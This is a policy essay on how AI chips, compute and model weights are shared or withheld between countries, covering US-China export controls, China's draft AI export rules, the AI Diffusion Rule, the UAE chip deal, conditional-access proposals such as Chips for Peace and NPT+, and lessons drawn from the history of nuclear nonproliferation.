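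The economic argument is stronger for countries that aren't rivals. A clinic in Ethiopia that can't get AI to help read scans is worse off, and nobody is safer. Yet controls aimed at China have repeatedly reached other countries, partly because a Chinese company refused chips at home can buy or rent them elsewhere. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a January 2025 Biden administration rule that capped the computing power most countries could import. Its critics included allies in the middle tier. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule before companies had to comply. But *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that on 16 November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for certain advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

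Removing those barriers would not be enough to bring AI to poor countries. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, counts 2.2 billion people still offline, and export licences matter far less to a village without a connection than to a data-centre company in Malaysia. On Ding's own account, a country also needs engineers.

### Keeping customers dependent

Huang's strategic argument starts with AI developers in China, who he says make up half the world's total. If they write for CUDA, the Nvidia software platform that much of the world's AI runs on, the models they publish will run best on Nvidia's chips. A company in Kenya that downloads one of those models then has a reason to buy Nvidia hardware, and its programmers learn CUDA in turn. If Chinese developers can get only Huawei chips, the same process favours Huawei. Huang said it would be a "horrible outcome" for the United States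 if DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer of open models, released a model on Huawei's hardware first.

Switching chips is expensive because it can mean rewriting software and retraining engineers, even when there is a nominal substitute (*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, 2026). The argument has also worked politically. In 2025, Huang persuaded President Trump to drop a ban on selling China the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier restrictions. According to Phenomenal World (2025), Huang argued that it was better for China to depend on American-designed chips than to have none.

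Patel pointed out that Anthropic already runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and Huang said this takes a lot of work. Patel later objected that Tesla and Apple sold excellent electric cars and phones in China, yet Chinese companies still built competitors that now dominate. Huang replied that "we are not a car". His argument was that drivers can change brands easily, but people stay with a type of processor for years because so much software depends on it.

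They are both right, but about different customers. A frontier lab can afford to rewrite its software for another chip, while a small company usually can't. So lock-in is weaker for the Chinese labs that most worry American officials than for the businesses in India, Africa and the Middle East that Huang wants Nvidia to win. It is a good reason to sell to those businesses, but a weaker reason to sell to the labs.

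Chips sold to create dependence also add to the buyer's computing power. Patel mainly argued that any additional compute helps a lab train a better model and run more copies of it. He asked how using American technology would stop a Chinese lab from launching the kind of cyberattack that Mythos made possible, and Huang answered, "There's no guarantee either way." At Stanford, Huang said the Chinese military would avoid American AI technology, just as the Pentagon avoids Chinese systems. But Tom's Hardware notes that, according to public documents, some Chinese universities with deep ties to the defence industry bought servers containing Nvidia's A100 chips.

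Customers' dependence gives the United States leverage only if it can threaten to stop selling, and each threat gives them another reason to look elsewhere. In January 2026, for example, Washington let Nvidia sell H200s to China, but on 17 November the company said it had stopped shipping them. Huo Jianguo, a former head of a Chinese trade-research academy, told Global Times that the United States eases its controls for a while and "then revokes the licenses". Lock-in requires customers to trust the supply. A Chinese company that has watched the rules change this often has strong reason to prepare for the next change, even if Washington reopens the market.

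Chen Jing, a vice president of a Chinese technology-research institute, told the paper that Chinese chips can already do much of the work of running trained models. He thinks training the next generation is harder, because thousands of chips must work together reliably for months. He expects Nvidia's hold on the Chinese market to weaken as developers invest in adapting their software to Chinese hardware.

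Supporters of control also respond to the claim that refusing to sell China chips makes it build its own by proposing to withhold the machines for making them. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) reports that equipment controls left Chinese chipmakers with severe bottlenecks and few usable chips. If so, Huang is right that a chip ban creates demand for substitutes, but he overestimates how quickly Chinese factories can meet it.

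### Depending on other people's permission

The argument from fairness begins with the fact that a few American companies own the leading closed models and Washington can restrict whom they serve. In June 2026, it made Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models by requiring a licence to provide them to any foreign person anywhere, including in allied countries. Fortune (2026) reports that Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI, another American supplier, for help with its cyber defences.

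Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes most countries as choosing between closed American systems and open-weight Chinese ones. Unlike AI shared in any other way, open weights can't be taken back, so a ministry that has downloaded a model can keep using it after a trade dispute or a change of government abroad. It also doesn't have to accept a much weaker model, since Fortune put DeepSeek's V4 about level with models that Anthropic and OpenAI had released only a few months earlier.

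This argument has two limits. A downloaded model still needs chips, which remain concentrated in the United States and China, so the ministry may no longer depend on a developer but would still depend on a chip supplier. The argument also gives little support to Nvidia's case, because selling H200s to a giant Chinese cloud company spreads power from one very large firm to another and hardly helps countries that have no such firm. Fairness is a much stronger reason to support open weights and affordable compute for poorer countries than to support sales to China.

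Some American plans to share AI aim to make other countries dependent on the United States. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for companies to export "full-stack" packages of hardware, models, software, applications and standards, with government help in closing the deals. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) criticises the plan for tying partners into American systems. Those countries would get more AI through the packages but have less control over it.

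### What governments promise and what they share

China makes the broadest promises. Its *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs in July 2025, calls AI an "international public good". The government supports open-source communities across borders and wants to help poorer countries build data centres and develop their own AI. But the plan promises an open flow of technology only for "non-sensitive" resources, and doesn't specify who decides what is sensitive.

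At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping urged countries to encourage open source and to avoid "new historical injustice in AI" in his speech *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance* (2026). He also objected to stretching the idea of national security too far, evidently referring to American controls. At the same conference, China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it had proposed a year earlier. The organization is based in Shanghai and is not part of the United Nations, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Its founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Ethiopia.

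Xi's specific pledges were modest. Over five years, China will offer developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars, or 1,000 a year between them. It will set up AI cooperation centres with six regional groups and help 30 countries use a Chinese weather-warning system. He promised no chips or computing power. The most valuable thing China shares is its open-weight models, which are released by companies rather than the government. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, thinks their popularity gives Beijing a rare chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. She adds that rising training costs and the growing risks of release push Chinese companies towards closed models.

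In August 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) warned against reading too much into Xi's praise of openness, since Xi had also called for AI to be secure and controllable. Two months later, Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to an account linked to state television, cited in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026), the controls would cover large models that used more than 10²⁶ operations in training, have more than 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), or rank among the world's ten most capable. China would also ban the export of models trained on what it calls "core data". The same account said that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had already registered and won the right to publish and license their models abroad. So China still allows models to be exported,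 but companies now need its permission for some of them.

By November 2026, the two largest AI powers had drawn their lines in quite different places:

| What is shared | United States, towards China | China, towards other countries (draft rules) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Licence required; Nvidia has stopped its licensed H200 shipments | AI chip design is on the control list |
| Rented compute | Licence required in certain cases, even if the data centre is in a third country | Simpler licensing for Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad |
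| Hosted access | OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China | Exempt |
| Model weights | The pre-release testing framework places no limits on open models after release | Controls on the most powerful models, with simpler licensing for open source; weights already public are exempt |

The exemption for hosted access makes commercial sense for China. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that it could let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while Beijing gains more oversight of sensitive transfers. On weights, Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that any American restrictions on the use of Chinese models were still under separate negotiation in August. The chip rules can't replace such restrictions because, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) observes, they may slow the training of future models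 but can't stop a Chinese lab from publishing one it has already trained.

India made access the theme of the AI summit it hosted in New Delhi in February 2026. According to Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, 91 countries and international organisations endorsed the final declaration. The summit also produced a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, meant to widen access to basic AI resources, but the declaration text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs only "takes note" of the charter and calls it voluntary and non-binding. India has done more at home. Its Press Information Bureau reports that a subsidised national facility offers more than 38,000 graphics processors, and that a public platform hosts over 9,500 datasets and 273 models for particular sectors. India does share these resources, but it does so to build up its own AI, and it relies on chips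 from foreign designers.

The United Nations can bring many countries together to discuss AI, but it has no chips to share. Delegations from 163 countries attended its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Many participants called for more investment in computing power, data and skills. *UN launches global AI governance dialogue*, from Compare the Cloud, reports that in the consultations beforehand, governments ranked building capacity first, while most companies, academics and civil-society groups ranked safety first. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked for funded commitments and ways to measure progress.

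In its assessment of the Geneva meeting, Chatham House says the UN process can't bind the United States or China, and will be most useful in helping other countries agree on common standards. It also suggests that groups of countries pool their computing resources. Pooling would let them share the chips they have, but they would still need someone to sell them more.

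## Proposals to share AI on conditions

A supplier can sell chips to a country on conditions such as safety rules, inspections, a promise not to pass the chips on, or political loyalty. The model is the nuclear bargain that grew out of President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. Under that bargain, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, accept inspection and get help with peaceful nuclear technology. Most proposals for AI would require safety measures in return for access, but the American government has mostly asked for other things in the deals it has made.

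### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an agreement led by the United States and its democratic allies but open to most countries willing to keep its terms. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, to a common standard limited to catastrophic risks, and deny non-members the means to build dangerous frontier models. The members that gain most from AI would also share the benefits with those that would otherwise gain little. The shared benefits would compensate countries for the cost of regulating, and the restrictions on non-members would stop them from undercutting the countries that regulate.

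The proposed regulation is lighter than the nuclear comparison suggests. Developers would test frontier models for dangerous capabilities before release, and the agreement would cover only models that have them. Governments would find the developers by monitoring who uses the most cloud computing.

The United States and its allies account for more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain, according to O'Keefe, so as suppliers they can offer a lot. A poorer member could choose among subsidised use of frontier models, help in adapting them, reserved computing capacity to run them, training and cash. An intergovernmental body would write the safety standards, and each member would put them into its own law. The body's experts would inspect members, members would assess one another, and powerful members would also use their intelligence services to check compliance. A country that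 broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and software.

Expulsion is such a heavy penalty for a first offence that the threat is hard to believe. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which also draws on the nuclear regime, would start with compulsory remedies and closer monitoring. Another proposal, the "Secure Chips Agreement" in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), would bar a country from importing advanced chips until an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI.

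O'Keefe acknowledges that his scheme works best when private companies build frontier models and governments regulate them in good faith. A government building a model for its own military is harder to hold to the rules. The scheme would also be much weaker if China stayed out and built an independent chip industry, so he leaves open whether to admit China. The first commitment also binds the suppliers, so the United States would have to regulate its own developers before asking Indonesia to do the same.

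### NPT+

A second proposal would require less of powerful states. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, call it "NPT+", after the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A few states would keep the most advanced AI to themselves and agree on norms for using it. They would compensate everyone else with economic help and perhaps hosted access to the models.

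The powers would mainly track goods crossing borders, perhaps by keeping a ledger of advanced chips or attaching location trackers to them, and no inspector would need to enter an American or Chinese data centre. They might disclose only their military doctrines to one another. If an outsider cheated, they could cut off its supplies, threaten it or withdraw promises to defend it. There would be no higher authority to penalise one of the powers for breaking the norms.

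Emery-Xu and colleagues leave the major powers so free because they find no clear case of such powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The powers did sign a ban on biological weapons, but they had nuclear weapons as a substitute, and the ban had no verification system.

That makes NPT+ easier to set up than Chips for Peace, but it does little about the risk of an accident inside a leading lab, as Emery-Xu and colleagues accept. If each advance remains dangerous and the powers always have reason to attempt the next one, having fewer developers lowers the risk without removing it. They think NPT+ would be enough only if the incentive to take such risks fades as the technology matures.

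They also raise the question, common to every conditional scheme, of whether people can benefit from AI without receiving the dangerous input. Hosted access may be enough for a clinic that reads scans. But if ordinary businesses need the same chips that train frontier models, withholding those chips would deny recipients too much of the benefit for them to keep to the bargain.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

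The cap on computing power that the Biden administration issued in January 2025, a week before it left office, was part of a conditional system for the whole world. This system, the AI Diffusion Rule, covered advanced chips and the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, describes its division of the world into three groups:

| Group | Treatment of advanced chips |
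|---|---|
| 18 close allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and South Korea | Almost no restrictions |
| About 120 other countries | Presumption of approval up to a national allocation, denial beyond it |
| Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia | Presumption of denial, whatever the quantity |

Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts the basic allocation at 50,000 chips per country, which a government could double by signing an agreement with Washington. Small orders needed no licence. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025), each recipient could have chips with a combined total processing performance of 26,900,000 a year. An H200 scores about 15,800, so that allowed

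26,900,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 1,700 chips.

A company that wanted to build something larger could apply for one of two kinds of approved status, according to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Companies from the United States and certain allied countries could get a single authorisation to build data centres almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries. Companies from other non-embargoed countries could get an authorisation for specified locations. The controls on weights applied only to closed models that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train and were at least as powerful as the best open-weight model.

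Technology companies objected strongly to the rule. Nvidia complained that it would restrict chips already common in gaming computers without making the United States safer. Companies more broadly complained that Washington was capping sales to customers who had done nothing wrong, some of whom would turn to Chinese suppliers. When the Trump administration rescinded the rule on 13 May 2025, the Commerce Department said it would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies and damaged diplomatic relations, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). The Associated Press's *Trump administration rescinds rule limiting AI chip exports to foreign markets* (2025) attributes the decision to complaints from the industry and from other countries.

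The first argument for the cap is that its exceptions spared small buyers, such as a university buying 500 chips. The buyers it would have affected were building clusters large enough to matter for frontier AI, and a government has good reason to ask who runs those clusters and how well they guard them. In the Federal Register's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Biden administration reasoned that advanced models could help someone build weapons of mass destruction, but could do great good with "validated entities operating under secure conditions". More broadly, the administration wanted to decide where the world's AI gets built, and Heim (2025), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, asked whether export controls could create an AI ecosystem led by the United States.

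The defenders have the stronger argument about small buyers. The threat to buy from China was also weak in the short run, if Huawei's computing capacity really was only a few per cent of Nvidia's. The industry's objection to the caps themselves was stronger, because a cap could block a well-secured project in a friendly country once other buyers there had used up the allocation. A company could avoid this by getting approved status, which meant more paperwork. Nobody ever had to comply, so there is no record to show how often any of this would have happened.

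The rescission was also incomplete. In July 2026, the regulations still contained a worldwide licence requirement for the most advanced chips, but the Commerce Department enforced it only for certain groups of countries and for companies with headquarters or parent companies in embargoed countries or Macau. A later administration could bring much of it back by changing the enforcement guidance.

### Deals in place of tiers

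The Trump administration prefers individual deals. Its American AI Exports Program, which the president ordered in July 2025, carries out the AI Action Plan's call for "full-stack" exports. Groups of companies propose export packages, and the government chooses which to support. The program rewards alignment with the supplier more than safety. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, June 2026) urged the administration to use the program as economic statecraft rather than to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. A buyer who would have got the chips without the program has no reason to make concessions for them.

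The most generous deal went to the United Arab Emirates, which had been in the Diffusion Rule's middle group. On 10 July 2026, the Commerce Department let the Emirati government and approved companies receive advanced chips without a licence. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists who qualifies. Emirati government agencies qualify, including the armed forces, but state-owned corporations and government contractors don't. Eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, qualify along with their subsidiaries. Two Emirati AI companies, G42 and Core42, also qualify, but their approval expires on 6 April 2027, and they must reapply if they haven't become American companies by then. Other companies can ask to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide.

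The Emirates' contributions in return are mostly political and financial. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* cites the country's military partnership with the United States, its commitment to stop the diversion of American technology, and its promise to match its own build-out with investment in American data centres. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) adds the country's growing role in Washington's strategy towards Iran. An American export-control officer in the Emirates works with local authorities to watch for smuggling. The rule doesn't require the Emirates to regulate frontier AI or let anyone test its models. It also doesn't limit the number of chips, although a year earlier the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, had recommended that any partnership with the Emirates or Saudi Arabia include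 safeguards to keep the Gulf states from overtaking the United States in compute (CNAS, 2025).

### Getting the chips back

An export licence controls delivery. Unlike a reactor, which needs new fuel, chips already running outside Abu Dhabi don't depend on further deliveries. If G42's approval lapses in April 2027, the company will need a licence for new chips but will still have the old ones.

The supplier keeps some leverage through newer chips, repairs, software updates and hosted models. This should strongly influence a government that wants a thriving AI industry for the next twenty years, but it would do less to restrain one that wanted to train a single dangerous model with the chips it already had.

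O'Keefe warned that a country might leave the agreement and keep the shared chips and weights, so benefits have to be valuable to recipients and still safe if they defect. Hosted access and reserved capacity in a data centre that the supplier controls meet this requirement because the supplier can easily withdraw them, but they also leave the recipient most dependent on the supplier. Chips meet it only if they have built-in controls that work after a sale. O'Keefe calls such controls speculative and doesn't know how well they would withstand a well-funded adversary.

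Another approach is to keep the owner of the chips within reach of American law, which is probably why the US government wants G42 and Core42 to become American companies. In February 2026, for example, Applied Materials agreed to pay the maximum fine, $252 million, for shipping chipmaking machines to China without a licence. The government would find it much harder to collect a fine from the Emirati armed forces, which may now receive the same chips.

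### Accepting a lower tier

Conditional schemes usually leave some countries with less than others. Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that NPT+ could avoid dividing the world into haves and have-nots, though they cite research suggesting that a formal guarantee of shared benefits can persuade weaker states to drop out of a race. O'Keefe notes that some in poorer countries think nuclear benefit-sharing fell short of its promises, and that China may offer technology with fewer conditions. He therefore wants recipients to help write the terms from the start.

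The US government sorted countries into groups under the Diffusion Rule before inviting comments, which it accepted until 15 May 2025, the day compliance was due to begin. The cap on AI chips was far above what many countries in the middle group were likely to buy, so they must have objected partly to the ranking itself. But the cap was a real obstacle for the United Arab Emirates, which wanted to host some of the world's largest data centres.

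The Emirates then negotiated its way out of the lower tier, and other governments will have noticed. Such a tier is unstable if countries can leave it through private deals, because each has more reason to bargain for an exception than to meet the common conditions. Few can bargain as well as the Emirates, whose investments in the United States are worth over $1 trillion, according to the Federal Register. The poorer countries that O'Keefe most wanted to include lack that money and military value.

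### Pressure from sellers and friends

In 2024, Emery-Xu and colleagues predicted that a regime of this kind would erode as companies that wanted to sell to excluded countries worked to weaken it and powerful states made exceptions for friendly countries. They added that the pressure to loosen a regime grows as the danger seems to recede, so it may need the most upkeep when people are least worried. Complaints from companies and foreign governments brought down the Diffusion Rule before it had restrained anyone, and the Emirates decision rewarded a friendly country.

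In the Emirates rule, Commerce says it intends to "favorably review" applications to export chips and servers involving MGX, an investment firm backed by the Emirati state. MGX had invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with the Trump family, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and called for the Commerce Secretary to testify. These facts don't prove that the investment influenced the rule, but the rule gives no reason for singling out MGX, so outsiders can't tell what the firm did to qualify. A published test, applied to every applicant, would make favouritism easier to detect.

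Conditions don't always loosen. Emirati companies that aren't on the approved list still need a licence, and approved ones remain subject to rules on military and other prohibited uses. On 16 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security also issued a rule to stop restricted users from reaching advanced chips remotely through data centres in third countries. These conditions are meant to keep chips from China and other adversaries, an aim that has support in both American parties. The safety conditions in Chips for Peace have not yet faced the same pressure, because the US government has never made chip shipments depend on how the buyer's country regulates frontier AI.

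## What nuclear controls achieved

Nuclear technology has the longest record of conditions on access, and the United States has tried to control it in four ways. It began with secrecy, then in 1946 offered to hand all dangerous nuclear work to an international body. From 1953 it shared civilian technology with countries that promised to use it peacefully, and after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 it worked with other suppliers to restrict nuclear exports. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than President Kennedy feared in 1963. Controls helped limit the number, but alliances and a lack of interest in the weapons probably mattered more.

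### Why control is possible at all

The Manhattan Project spent far more on producing fissile material than on designing the bombs. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, reports that 60 per cent of the budget went to Oak Ridge, a site built mainly to enrich uranium, and 4 per cent to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs.

Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the type of atom a uranium bomb needs. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical but slightly heavier. An enrichment plant turns the uranium into a gas and feeds it into a centrifuge, a cylinder spinning at very high speed. The heavier molecules gather nearer the wall, so the plant can draw off gas that is a little richer in uranium-235. One pass isn't enough, so engineers connect the machines in a series of stages. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (Physics Today,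 2008) say that even early centrifuges need only 30 to 40 stages to produce weapons-grade uranium.

Most of the enrichment needed for bomb material is already done in making reactor fuel. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. If a plant loses none of the 7, it must remove about 825 atoms of uranium-238 to reach the 4 per cent that a typical power station uses, leaving 7 in 175. To reach 90 per cent, it must remove only about 167 more. A plant that makes reactor fuel can therefore begin turning that fuel into bomb material within days, according to Physics Today.

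The other route is plutonium, which forms in uranium fuel inside a reactor. Plutonium is a different element from uranium, so a chemical process called reprocessing can separate it from the used fuel.

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a bomb. It is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of uranium enriched to 80 per cent, or about 51 kilograms of uranium-235, though Ord notes that it would have worked with less. Inspectors can weigh these amounts, and for decades only very large plants could produce them.

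### Secrecy

The Manhattan Project hid its main laboratory in the New Mexico desert, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, restricted what each group of scientists knew. Soviet spies still got in, including Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team and gave Moscow a detailed account of the plutonium bomb. By one Soviet estimate, the spies sent home 10,000 typed pages. Ord reports that historians often estimate that the spying saved the Soviet programme one to two years.

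Secrecy also revealed information. In 1940, Soviet scientists noticed that the names of leading physicists were disappearing from the journals and worked out that the Americans must be building a bomb. In August 1945, the US government published the Smyth Report, an official history meant to set out what scientists could and couldn't discuss. The first edition mentioned a problem with reactors that the second left out. Soviet readers compared the two sentence by sentence and inferred from the deletion that the problem was important. By then, Hiroshima had revealed the most valuable secret, that a bomb could be built at all, so any government that funded a programme could be confident of getting results.

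Congress nevertheless wrote secrecy into law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, often called the McMahon Act, put nuclear work under a civilian commission and stopped the United States from sharing nuclear information even with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. Britain went on to develop its own bomb, which it tested in 1952.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, which surprised most American planners. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, compare two earlier forecasts. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who managed much of America's wartime science, had advised in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Groves usually estimated twenty years. His estimate relied partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, which he wouldn't discuss, so few people could challenge it, and President Truman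 believed him. The United States and Britain controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade ore by the end of the war, but Ord points out that low-grade ore is too plentiful for anyone to monopolise uranium for long.

If spying sped up the Soviet bomb by one or two years, perfect security would have extended the American monopoly only to 1950 or 1951. Secrecy did more to mislead Washington about how long the monopoly would last than to prolong it.

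### International ownership

In March 1946, a group of consultants led by Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, wrote the Acheson-Lilienthal Report for the State Department. They thought inspection alone could not stop a government from misusing its own nuclear plants, so they proposed that a United Nations authority own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make bomb material. Countries would run their own power stations on fuel that the authority supplied. The authority would spread its plants across many countries so that no country would be left with all of them if the arrangement collapsed. The plan relied on treating the fuel to make it useless for weapons, which doesn't work reliably, as Groves and other critics said at the time.

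Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present an American plan to the UN. "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead," Baruch began, in a speech quoted by Williams (2005). His version was tougher than the consultants'. It called for swift punishment of violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto, and it left mining and refining to private companies. The Soviet Union would have to open its uranium resources to a survey at the start, but the United States would give up its bombs only at the end.

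Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed roughly the reverse. Countries would ban nuclear weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, the veto would remain, and each state would punish violations under its own laws. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which ended its chances of adoption.

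The order of the steps was a serious obstacle. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, said the Soviet Union had only two bargaining cards: American ignorance of its uranium supplies and of its scientific progress. Baruch was asking it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue the talks.

A fairer order of steps probably wouldn't have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that it failed for several reasons, any of which might have been enough. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown it which Soviet sites to bomb. Stalin was committed to building a bomb, and historians doubt that he would have accepted any international control. Baruch and his advisers preferred no deal to a compromise because they expected the United States to stay ahead for decades. Both sides would have had to fear an arms race more than they feared each other,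 and neither did.

The failure is good evidence that rivals struggle to agree when one of them has a monopoly. It is much weaker evidence about whether international ownership would work, because no government ever handed over a mine or a reactor.

### Atoms for Peace and the treaty

By the end of 1953, three countries had tested nuclear weapons. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN that December, Eisenhower proposed that governments contribute uranium to an international agency for peaceful use. Congress loosened the McMahon Act the following year, and the United States began supplying reactors, fuel and training abroad. The resulting agency, the IAEA, opened in 1957. It inspects nuclear plants but doesn't own them, and *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* describes it as much weaker than the body planned in 1946.

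The US government wanted influence as well as goodwill. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) quotes a 1957 government report predicting that America's lead in civilian nuclear technology would make other countries more willing to accept safeguards.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, made this exchange general and gave its members a right to peaceful nuclear technology. It recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. These five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, and the other members give up nuclear weapons and accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Almost every country has joined. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

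Safeguards work much like an audit. At an ordinary power station, inspectors can count the fuel assemblies and use seals and cameras to check that nobody moves them between visits. The work is harder at a reprocessing plant, where plutonium flows through pipes as a liquid. Suppose such a plant starts the year with 300 kilograms of plutonium, receives 1,000 and ships out 900 (these figures are invented). It should have 400 left, but inspectors measure 397. The material unaccounted for is

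300 + 1,000 − 900 − 397 = 3 kg.

That is less than half a significant quantity. But if the plant can measure the plutonium coming in only to within 1 per cent, the error on 1,000 kilograms is about 10 kilograms, and inspectors can't tell whether nothing is missing or enough for a bomb. At large plants, they therefore watch how the material moves as well as checking the books.

The IAEA can't stop a government from taking the plutonium, but it tries to raise the alarm early enough for other governments to act. For separated plutonium, its goal is to do so within about a month. At first, it mainly checked what countries declared. Iraq belonged to the treaty and still built a secret enrichment programme in the 1980s. Miller judges that Iraq was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the 1991 Gulf War, fought mainly for other reasons, led to the end of the programme. In 1992, IAEA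 analysis showed that North Korea had probably already made enough plutonium for one or two bombs, but other governments still failed to stop it.

After Iraq, the IAEA wrote the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors access to more sites. It binds only countries that accept it.

### Restricting the suppliers

India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor from Canada, using heavy water from the United States. It had promised to use both peacefully, and it called the test a peaceful explosion. The main nuclear exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree to require IAEA safeguards on what they sell. In 1978, the United States began refusing nuclear exports to countries that didn't accept safeguards on all their nuclear plants, including those they had built themselves. The rest of the group didn't adopt that rule until 1992.

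The United States also pressed other suppliers to cancel particular sales. In the 1970s, Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan all sought enrichment or reprocessing technology, saying they needed it for nuclear energy. Miller finds that Washington blocked the exports or secured tighter safeguards, at least in part, in all five cases.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working in the Netherlands for the European enrichment consortium Urenco, copied its centrifuge designs and took them home. He used his European contacts to equip a plant that made the fuel for Pakistan's first bomb. He then sold old parts and blueprints to Iran and Libya, according to Physics Today. He also offered them to Iraq, which suspected a trap and declined.

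Centrifuges also made enrichment much easier to hide. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes the physicist Scott Kemp on the wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, which employed 12,000 people at its peak and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a centrifuge plant that could make one bomb's worth of uranium a year would have fitted in a school cafeteria and run on a diesel generator. Such a plant might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014. A typical centrifuge plant uses about as much power for its size as a food-service building, so satellites can't find it by its heat.

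In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) questions how long technology controls can work. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that he had studied 21 centrifuge programmes and concluded that the technical barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s. Running a research programme remains hard, which seems to be why Libya and possibly Iraq failed.

That exception matters more than Kemp's conclusion suggests. Libya had parts and drawings from Khan's network but hadn't produced a bomb by the time it agreed to give up its programme. For a poorly run state, having to smuggle components and hide the work could make a difficult project fail.

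### Fewer nuclear states than Kennedy feared

At a press conference in March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, Kennedy said he was haunted by the possibility of ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. In 1975 there were six, or seven counting India, and there are nine now. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, while Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

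Kennedy was warning about what might happen if diplomacy failed, so the gap between his numbers and the real ones doesn't measure the effect of controls. The number of countries that tried to build a bomb is a better starting point. Miller counts seventeen weapons programmes since 1954, and seven of them produced a bomb. The number of nuclear states stayed low because few countries tried, and most of those that did failed, gave up or had not yet succeeded.

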